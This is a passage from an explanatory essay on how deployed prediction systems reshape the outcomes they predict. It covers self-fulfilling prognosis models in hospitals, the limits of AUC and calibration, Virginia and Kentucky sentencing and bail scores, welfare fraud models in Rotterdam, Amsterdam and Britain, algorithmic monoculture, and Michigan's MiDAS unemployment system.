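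Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions that analysts usually add for other reasons. With a penalty of δ, retraining divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. If δ is 4, the doubling becomes multiplication by two fifths, and the predictions settle at a third of each video's quality. They rank the videos correctly but are much too low, because actual watch times are five thirds of the quality. Analysts can also measure the feedback from three successive versions of the model. If a prediction changes by 10 between the first two versions and by 4 between the next two, the ratio of the changes is 0.4. Multiplying that by 1 + δ, which is 5 here, gives a feedback strength of 2.

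The calculation requires the feedback to stay the same from round to round. Hardt also covers feedback that differs between videos, where the final ranking may not match their quality.

Hardt calls the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model a "stable signal". For videos, that might be quality, but the proof holds even if the signal isn't worth finding. If investigators in the benefits office have always looked harder at people with irregular earnings, their habit is also a stable signal, and retraining would converge towards it.

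Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that analysts can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people react, but also gives an example in which such predictions are as inaccurate as possible. If the forecaster announces a chance of 50 per cent or less, the true chance is one percentage point higher than announced, and if the forecaster announces more than 50 per cent, it is one point lower. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has a squared error of about 0.25, the largest error possible here. Always announcing 0 per cent, or always 100, would give an error of 0.01.

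Those two extremes score equally well, but if the outcome is eviction, almost every tenant keeps their home under one and loses it under the other. Perdomo mentions in a footnote that analysts can choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome instead of a correct forecast. Minimizing that loss then favors that outcome, but somebody has to decide which outcome to reward.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it from the resulting data. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. But they also find that retraining on a sample distorted by the predictions can improve the guarantees about how well a model will generalize.

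An institution can't use the original theory to judge whether it should have installed a system at all. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) that the theory compares deployed models with each other but not with having no model, so it can't define the effect of deployment.

### A model that scores better when patients do worse

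In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) study what happens when doctors start using a model's predictions to decide whom to treat. The doctors treat a patient if the predicted chance of some outcome is above a threshold. The researchers call the model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old policy.

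In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use less of it. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest, and its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit and has stopped treating those who do. More patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, as the model predicted, and the model ranks patients by survival more accurately than before.

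The cancer centre is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

A hypothetical hospital treats everyone in two groups of 100 patients, and 70 survive in the first group and 50 in the second. The hospital then uses a model trained on these results to reserve treatment for the first group. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 25 in 100.

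When a model gives only two scores, AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the higher-scoring group and the share of deaths that were in the lower-scoring group. Before the change, these shares are 70 out of 120 and 50 out of 80, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards, they are 70 out of 95 and 75 out of 105, so the AUC rises to 0.73 and the model appears considerably better, even though 25 more people have died.

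Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps every group and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook, deploying the model can't lower its AUC, whatever the AUC was originally. In their simulations, the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects weren't unusually large.

A rise in AUC can also be good news. It depends on whom the hospital treated before and on whether the model predicts something good, such as survival, or something bad, such as a heart attack:

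| The hospital now treats | It used to treat | If AUC rises, deployment was | If AUC falls, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

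In each row, only one group's treatment changes, so if the groups' outcomes have moved further apart, that group's outcomes must have changed. In the last row, for example, the hospital has started treating high-risk patients. If AUC rises, those patients are having more heart attacks than before, so the treatment is hurting them.

### Why calibration gives no reassurance

Someone at the invented hospital could have noticed the problem by checking calibration, because the model still predicts that half the second group will survive and only a quarter do. But a model that saved lives would also fail this check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if using it changes no group's outcomes.

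The proof is short. A model that is calibrated before deployment predicts each group's survival rate under the old policy. If it is also calibrated afterwards, it predicts the rate under the new policy as well, so the two rates must be equal. The difference between them is

(new treatment − old treatment) × (survival with treatment − survival without)

where treatment is 1 if the hospital treats the group and 0 if it doesn't. For the second group this is (0 − 1) × (0.50 − 0.25), a loss of 25 percentage points. The product is zero only if the group's treatment stayed the same or made no difference. So a model that passes the calibration check both times has done nothing for anyone's survival.

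This is consistent with Perdomo's proof that calibrated predictions are always available. Those predictions match the outcomes that occur after deployment, which may differ from the outcomes before it. For instance, the bank's stable model correctly predicts that 76.7 per cent of the first group will miss a payment, but only 70 per cent missed one before the bank used any model.

A failed calibration check is useful if somebody asks why it failed. Survival in the second group fell below the prediction just after the hospital withdrew treatment, which strongly suggests that the withdrawal caused the drop. But analysts usually respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The retrained model predicts 25 per cent survival for the second group, which is now correct. Further retraining would leave the model unchanged, so it is performatively stable. A doctor who joins the hospital the following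 year will find a well-calibrated model, with an AUC of 0.73, that recommends against treating patients who have only a one in four chance of survival. The analysts no longer use the records showing that half of these patients used to survive.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a self-fulfilling prediction could persist as medicine improves. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for some stem-cell transplant recipients, so they don't get ECMO and more of them die. ECMO may later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it no longer offers it to them.

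The proofs assume one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. They also assume that the old policy treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated cases to later work, including old policies that already varied between patients. If many kinds of patient shared a score, gains for some could cancel losses for others, and the model would stay calibrated even though its use had changed outcomes a good deal. The paper shows that harmful models can pass the usual checks in ordinary conditions, so passing them doesn't prove that a model is beneficial. It contains no data from real hospitals and doesn't establish how often harmful models pass.

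Regulators seem to rely on them nonetheless. The paper looked at guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency and found that the monitoring it described was mostly of predictive performance.

### Measuring what the treatment does

AUC and calibration compare predictions with outcomes, but the invented hospital needs to compare outcomes with and without treatment. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which the same prediction supports opposite decisions, depending on how the patients in the training data were treated. A model predicts that a patient will die soon. Aggressive treatment might help if the model learned from patients who had received minimal treatment, but palliative care would be kinder if those patients had already received the most aggressive treatment available.

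One alternative is to predict what would happen under each possible action. For a patient with liver disease, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating survival without a transplant, with an immediate transplant and with a later one. Suppose the invented hospital did this and learned that 65 of the first group would survive untreated. Treatment would then save 5 people in the first group and 25 in the second.

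| Policy | First group surviving | Second group surviving | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Treat only the first group | 70 | 25 | 95 | 0.73 |
| Treat only the second group | 65 | 50 | 115 | 0.58 |

If the hospital can treat only 100 people, it should treat the second group. Doing so saves 20 more lives than treating the first, even though that policy has the lowest AUC of the three.

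The figure of 65 is hard to estimate when the hospital has never left the first group untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that such estimates need either large, detailed randomized trials or records in which nothing unmeasured affected both the treatment and the outcome. The second condition is hard to meet. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a system could learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, and give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. But doctors may ignore a poor prediction because the patient looks stronger than the score implies, and then the treatment will seem more effective than it is.

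Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model in use with a cluster randomized trial. Randomly selected doctors get access to the model, the others work without it, and the researchers compare the two groups' patient outcomes. Comparing the hospital before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have changed in the meantime.

The benefits office could run a trial on its 200 flagged claims by suspending payments for a random half while investigating, continuing to pay the other half, and comparing rent arrears six months later. With 100 tenants in each half, the trial would detect only a large difference, but the director most needs to know about a large one.

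Even a trial measures only the outcomes someone chose to record. If the office compared the two halves by money recovered, suspension might do better. Unlike a measure of accuracy, a trial can show whether a system advances a goal, but it can't show whether the goal is right.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Many predictions become false because people act on them. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route planner that recommends the fastest road, which then fills with drivers who follow the recommendation. If warnings generally prevent the harm they predict, concern about self-fulfilling systems might seem exaggerated.

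Whether acting on a prediction makes it come true depends largely on what people do in response. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will return soon after discharge, and staff respond to a high score with extra follow-up care, which can keep the patient from returning. The other predicts death, and doctors may respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely.

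The objection is right about a large class of systems, but it also means that accuracy is an even worse guide. Suppose the invented hospital's situation were reversed, so that 70 of the first group and 25 of the second survive without treatment, and the hospital uses a model to find the weaker group and treat it. Treatment raises survival in that group to 50, and the model's AUC drops from 0.73 to 0.60. A manager who saw only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving 25 lives.

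The Epic sepsis tool's AUC in use fell well short of the advertised figure. The tool may have been a poor predictor, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a result like this could also arise if doctors acted on the warnings and saved some of the patients. We can't tell from the AUC which explanation is correct.

Retraining causes a further problem when acting on a prediction makes it false. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy case in which an outcome always happens if the model puts its chance below one half and never happens otherwise. In a hospital version, the model predicts that every patient will return, so nurses visit them all and nobody returns. The retrained model predicts that nobody will return, so the visits stop and everyone comes back. Retraining keeps alternating between these two predictions, and each new model fits the latest data perfectly. The fixed prediction with the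 lowest error is a chance of exactly one half, but it is always wrong because the nurses keep visiting and nobody returns.

Merton thought that institutions could break a self-fulfilling prophecy by changing what follows from the belief. In the four years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. The economy and other things also changed, so this comparison can't establish how much of the fall was due to the laws. But it is clear how insurance could help, because an insured depositor has little reason to rush to withdraw money, even if a rumour that the bank is failing is true.

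The benefits office could do something similar without changing its model, by phoning a tenant with a high score instead of suspending her claim. If she corrected her reported income that day, no overpayment would build up, and her claim would count as a false positive in an annual accuracy check.

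## Do deployed systems carry social disparities forward?

With its threshold at 20, the benefits office wrongly suspends 31 per cent of the correct claims from tenants with irregular earnings and 6 per cent of those from tenants with steady ones. This disparity is large, but the figures don't show how much the software contributed to it. Before the office used the software, investigators picked claims on tip-offs and hunches, and they may have treated irregular earners just as badly. To find out what the software changed, someone has to estimate which claims the investigators would have picked this year without it.

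A system reproduces a disparity if it keeps the disparity at its present size, and amplifies it if it makes the disparity larger. It can also shrink it. Suppose the investigators would have suspended 140 correct claims, the same number as the software, in one of three ways:

| Irregular earners suspended | Steady earners suspended | Gap | Effect of the software's gap of about 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
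| 74 of 337 (22%) | 66 of 563 (12%) | 10 points | Amplification |
| 104 of 337 (31%) | 36 of 563 (6%) | 25 points | Reproduction |
| 124 of 337 (37%) | 16 of 563 (3%) | 34 points | Reduction |

The answer can also depend on how the disparity is measured. If the investigators had time for only half as many cases as the software and chose them in the same proportions, they would have suspended about 15 per cent of the irregular earners and 3 per cent of the steady ones. Compared with that, the software doubles the gap in percentage points but leaves the ratio at roughly five to one.

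Legitimation means that people come to see a disparity as an objective finding. A manager might worry about an investigator who kept choosing cleaners and delivery riders to investigate, but accept the same choices from a computer. To find evidence of legitimation, researchers have to study what people believe and do. They could show officials identical decisions with and without a score attached, or check whether claimants appeal less often when a computer flagged them. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that a computer's recommendations can gain authority through an organisation's rules and habits of delegation, but they treat this as a hypothesis to test.

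### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia adopted a risk score to lock up fewer people. A 1994 reform had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and the state aimed to free up prison beds by keeping 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, a prosecutor or probation officer filled in a points checklist for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines otherwise recommended jail or prison. The points predicted a new felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous spells of incarceration added only nine. If the total was below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment.

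Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, began by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter, which shows that the judges were paying attention to the box.

The two economists then estimated the effect on the whole system by comparing changes in sentences after 2002 between defendants who were eligible for the score and those who weren't. Judges became more lenient towards people with a tick and harsher towards people without one, so the net effect on incarceration was close to zero. Reoffending didn't fall either. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point, and most of the alternative estimates showed no significant change.

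White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get the low-risk rating than Black defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence. Previous incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to this disparity. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the racial gap in sentences widened statewide, although the disparity in scores gave reason to expect it. They couldn't rule out an increase of up to 12 per cent in Black defendants' sentences relative to White defendants'. Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had the scores, so the statewide result looks most like reproduction of an existing disparity.

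In the courts where the score had the most influence, the result was closer to amplification, with Black defendants' sentences growing by about 17 per cent relative to White defendants'. Part of the increase came from the scores and part from the judges, who were more willing to overlook a high score if the defendant was White. Judges who respond strongly to a score may be unusual in other ways, and Stevenson and Doleac call the finding a red flag without claiming that it holds generally.

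Age mattered more than race. After Virginia introduced the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. In practice, judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for an alternative punishment, and they gave alternative punishments to 16 per cent of the defendants without such a recommendation. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to spare those under 23 from incarceration.

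Stevenson and Doleac doubt that the judges were misjudging young people's risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less mature and many will grow out of crime. The checklist was designed to predict reoffending, but the judges also cared about how much blame a defendant deserved. In this case, basing a score on one goal did not stop the judges from pursuing others.

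That helps explain why results in court were so much weaker than researchers had predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, and could also reduce racial disparities. Their simulation replaced the judge with the algorithm, whereas most courts give the score to a judge who can ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the Virginia study, find that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

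### Judges who went back to their old ways

The Virginia score lost much of its influence over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac couldn't distinguish it from zero. Judges spared 45 to 50 per cent of low-risk defendants in the early years but only 35 to 40 per cent by the end of the data in 2017. Training and novelty may have boosted the early figures, or judges may have found that the score didn't help. In a statewide survey, 38 per cent of judges said they relied primarily on their own experience.

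Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions. The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

Kentucky's scores also helped White defendants more than Black ones, though not because the scores were more biased than the judges. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. In a made-up example, a rural county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and a city has 500 of each. Rural judges release an extra 10 per cent of each group, and city judges release an extra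 2 per cent of each. Overall, releases rise by 7.1 percentage points for White defendants and 3.3 for Black defendants, even though every judge treated the two groups alike. An audit of the score or of any single court wouldn't find this disparity.

The fading effects are evidence against a simple version of lock-in. If a score fixed its goal in place, its influence on decisions should grow as staff and routines adapt to it, but in both states its influence shrank. The score was also easy to ignore. Virginia judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but for a low-risk defendant the guidelines allowed either the normal sentence or the alternative. A judge could therefore ignore the tick without explanation, and this was no harder in 2017 than in 2002. The case fails the test's condition that a system must be harder to leave than it was to adopt.

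Virginia kept its sentencing checklist, but judges gradually stopped acting on it. Their own way of sentencing, including its racial disparities, was more durable. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed when Virginia revised the checklist's score in 2013 and removed the questions about employment and marriage. By then the score may have had too little influence for the revision to matter.

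Evidence that a score's influence fades applies only to advice that people are free to ignore. It therefore offers no reassurance to claimants at a benefits office where the software suspends payments before staff can disregard the score.

### Does a score make a decision look objective?

Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only make the guidelines harsher. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. Yet after the state introduced the score, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent.

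Stevenson and Doleac think that judges used low scores to protect themselves from political backlash. A judge who releases someone who then commits another crime can face a public outcry, while few people notice when a judge imprisons someone unnecessarily. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made leniency easier to defend. The score gave a ranking but no probability of reoffending, so it's hard to attribute their leniency to having learned how low the risk was.

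Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, separating the effect of authority from that of information. The predictions judges received stayed the same during this period, but the recommendations attached to them changed. The new recommendations altered judges' decisions without adding any information about the defendants.

Both studies suggest that an official recommendation can make a decision easier to take. Neither establishes that scores legitimate disparities, meaning that judges or the public see a racial or class difference as more justified because a score contained it. The closest evidence is an experiment by Skeem and colleagues that Stevenson and Doleac describe, in which practising judges sentenced defendants in written cases. Risk assessments amplified the gap between richer and poorer defendants, possibly by bringing stereotypes about poor people to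 mind, though legitimation may also explain the effect.

### Two Dutch cities and a British department

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its welfare recipients for possible fraud, and investigated those with the highest scores. The inputs included people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke, according to Lighthouse Reports. This group of investigative journalists spent two years seeking the model, its code and its training data. The city agreed to share the model and accidentally sent the training data too (Global Voices' *Undertones*, 2023). Having all three let outsiders examine the system in a way that is rarely possible. They found that it appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity (*rotterdam risk score*).

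The investigation is good evidence of a disparity in the scores, but it doesn't establish whether Rotterdam's caseworkers would have chosen a fairer list. The model may have amplified their bias, copied it or reduced it. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, likewise confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

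Amsterdam compared its model, Smart Check, with existing practice before piloting it. The model used 15 pieces of data to decide which new welfare applications deserved investigation, a choice caseworkers had been making themselves. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth. The city also expected it to pick applications better than staff could, so that fewer people would face a needless investigation.

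Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applications from April to July 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that shortly before the pilot, officials readily handed over their code and documents, confident that they had built a fair system. A joint investigation with *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the model was neither fair nor effective in live use. The city had already revised it once after finding bias in testing, but some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the model after the pilot.

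The test and pilot results may differ partly because the historical files covered only a selected set of cases, while the pilot put every new application through the model. Whatever the cause, an institution that relied on the tests alone would have deployed Smart Check believing it reduced discrimination.

Amsterdam had also changed its goal without changing the model's target much. According to *Trouw*, in an account also carried by the Pulitzer Center, the city wanted to stop vulnerable people from running up debts, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. But the model still selected applications worth investigating, as a model built to catch cheats would. Helping people fill in the form might have served the new goal better. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic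 discrimination*, similarly suggests that it might be better to focus on preventing fraud.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to choose which claims for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. The Guardian's *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (2024) reported on an internal analysis that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet analysed race or sex. It said the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because staff always made the final decision.

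Staff can limit the harm by clearing a claimant whom the model wrongly flagged. But they can't give back the weeks the claimant spent waiting for the money, and they don't see the claims the model passed over. Staff in Amsterdam could overrule Smart Check at three steps, and the city still considered the disparity in who got flagged a reason to stop.

A finding of "significant disparity" also does not show whom caseworkers would have chosen to investigate. A department could find out by randomly splitting a month's claims in half, using the model to select claims for investigation from one half and having caseworkers select from the other. It would then count how many people in each demographic group were investigated in each half despite having nothing wrong with their claims.

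### When every institution uses the same system

A system's errors become more serious if many institutions share it, because it wrongly rejects the same people each time. Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to five employers, whose human screeners each overlook 30 per cent of them and make their mistakes independently. About two people are rejected by all five employers, since 0.3⁵ is about 0.0024. Now suppose all five employers buy the same software, which overlooks 20 per cent. Each employer screens more accurately than before, but all five reject the same 200 people.

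In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that when competing firms adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their hiring can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own screeners. When firms screen separately, a good candidate whom one firm overlooks gets a fresh assessment at the next, which does not happen when they share a ranking.

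Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured the effect on applicants by dividing the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the software above, that is 0.2 divided by 0.00032, or 625. In their experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

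The arithmetic assumes that human screeners decide independently, which they probably don't. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés suggests that many screeners share a racial prejudice. Replacing these screeners with common software might therefore concentrate rejections less than the arithmetic suggests, or just concentrate rejections on different people.

Employers with jobs to fill also can't reject everyone. If there are 700 jobs for 1,000 applicants, 300 people miss out however the employers choose. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg took this into account in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) and found that a shared ranking gives more applicants their first choice, because anyone above the cutoff gets offers from every employer and can pick. Applicants just below it are rejected by all of them. A welfare office that suspends a claim has no vacancy to fill, so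 neither the limit on rejections nor the gain in first choices applies to benefits.

Later research found that shared failures are common in commercial AI. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) examined text, image and speech systems on 11 datasets. Every available system failed on some people's data, and improving individual systems rarely reduced the number of people affected. For images of skin conditions, the models' shared failures showed a racial disparity that was absent from human experts' judgements. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had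 made them.

Buying from different suppliers may therefore offer less protection than it seems to. But these studies tested models on datasets and didn't follow people through real applications, so they can't establish how many people have been shut out of work or credit in this way.

### Is fairness the right thing to measure?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook that contains *Classification* and *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, now thinks that research on algorithmic fairness has mostly asked too narrow a question. The best-known example is COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Even if the two rates had been equal, Narayanan argues, courts would still have been jailing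 people for crimes they hadn't committed yet. Many philosophers and lawyers object to that whatever the defendant's race.

Hiring software provides another example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its product can predict job performance. When journalists tested one system that scored video interviews, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. Such a product could pass a bias audit if applicants from every group were equally likely to have a bookshelf behind them. Passing the audit would then give employers a reason to trust a meaningless score.

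Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so poorer people are subject to them more often. Narayanan argues that no standard definition of fairness covers this disparity, because each applies to a single system at a time. For the same reason, these definitions don't cover repeated rejection of the same person by different systems.

Some disparities also raise political questions that no formula can settle. In 2016, White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. If so, its system was probably reproducing the segregation and income gaps of American cities. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how far a company ought to make up for that history.

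Measuring disparities has nevertheless led to some being fixed, and Narayanan concedes several cases. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, Facebook changed how it delivered advertisements, and a British police force altered a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan writes that none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny. The researchers who found the flaw in the health-cost score also began with a racial comparison, which led them to discover that the score's prediction target was badly chosen. Critics sometimes argue that small repairs reduce pressure for deeper reform, but Narayanan admits that this is hard to test.

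The Virginia study supports a different part of Narayanan's case, his claim that a model's statistics are only loosely related to what happens to people. An 11-point racial gap in the ratings produced no detectable change in the statewide gap in sentences. In Kentucky, a modest difference in how judges responded to the score produced a gap that nobody could have found in the score itself. Fairness measures are more useful when researchers apply them to final decisions and compare the results with earlier human decisions.

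They still can't determine whether a decision is worth making at all. Narayanan prefers studies that put a value on what each side stands to lose. In one such study, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is a grave harm, and that detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score can identify such people.

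## Why stopping a system can cost more than starting it

An institution that decides a system does more harm than good still has to remove it. The third premise of the argument is that a system is harder to stop than to start. Reversal cost is the time, money and outside pressure needed to undo a deployed system or change its goal.

Some parts of stopping a system can be much harder than others. The director of the benefits office could end automatic suspensions with one email. If the office had suspended 200 claims a year for five years, one investigator would need about twenty months to recheck those 1,000 decisions at three hours each. To replace the software, the office would have to pay the penalty in the supplier's contract. If the office started looking for underpaid tenants instead, the director would have to defend the change to everyone who had wanted the original checks.

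### A ratchet towards control

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) argues that welfare systems shift easily from supporting people to controlling them and rarely shift back. Most systems do some of both, but the two differ in who bears the loss when a system flags the wrong person. A support-oriented system spends state money on somebody who would have managed alone, while a control-oriented system takes away the recipient's benefits or imposes a penalty.

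Dedyaev thinks the drift comes from what agencies can count. An agency can put recovered money and detected violations into its next budget request, and a politician can announce them. Both find it much harder to point to a family that would have become homeless and didn't. Ordinary budget pressure therefore favours detection, even if nobody sets out to make the system harsher. Combining this with Pierson's theory of increasing returns, Dedyaev concludes that reversing the drift takes a court order, a new law or a public scandal. He calls the whole process an institutional ratchet.

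To test the idea, Dedyaev followed six American state and county systems across fourteen points in time. At each point he rated six features: whether the system did what its owners said it did, how well people could appeal, how firmly the law required it, where people exercised judgement, which results the agency publicised, and who bore the consequences of errors. He based the resulting 84 ratings on 52 documents.

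This is a small test, and the person who proposed the theory did all the rating. Dedyaev chose each case for the part of the mechanism it might reveal, so the six can't show how common the drift is. Public documents are also more plentiful around conflicts, so he may have missed quieter changes in either direction. Fourteen points across six systems provide only eight changes to observe, and only the Michigan case included a forced reversal.

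The results also narrowed the theory, because Dedyaev found the ratchet only in systems that can punish people, that leave little room for human judgement before the computer produces its result, and that the law increasingly entrenches. A child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stayed much the same through nine years of evaluations, press investigation and federal scrutiny, and budget pressure didn't make it harsher.

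### Fifty thousand fraud cases in Michigan

The evidence that stopping a system can cost more than starting it comes mainly from Michigan's unemployment agency. The federal district court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system's history in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Around 2010 the state hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to oversee work on a new computer system, and in August 2011 it hired FAST Enterprises to write the software. The consultants advised the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because staff thought such a finding too punitive. They also advised that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to check, but the agency let the software decide.

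The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. It was a set of written rules, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", as a judge put it. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The rules had no way to establish intent, but MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud if no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same when claimants ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information.

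The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. When a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded the money and then moved to collect it from tax refunds and wages. Some cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology, so people could face questions about benefits they had stopped claiming years earlier. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In 2015 she received a bill for $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. The notices were in her online account, but she had no claim open and had been deleting the agency's emails.

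Much of the error arose because the agency often had only the total wages an employer paid a worker in a quarter, and spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earns 1,300 dollars a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Dividing her 6,500 dollars by thirteen makes it look as though she earned 500 dollars in every week she claimed benefits.

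The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from 3 million dollars to more than 69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review, and the state laid off many of the staff whose work the software had taken over. As early as April 2014, an administrative law judge in one appeal blamed a fraud finding on a glitch in the new system. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a hearing. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld 8 per cent of the fraud findings they reviewed, compared with 21 per cent of the agency's other decisions.

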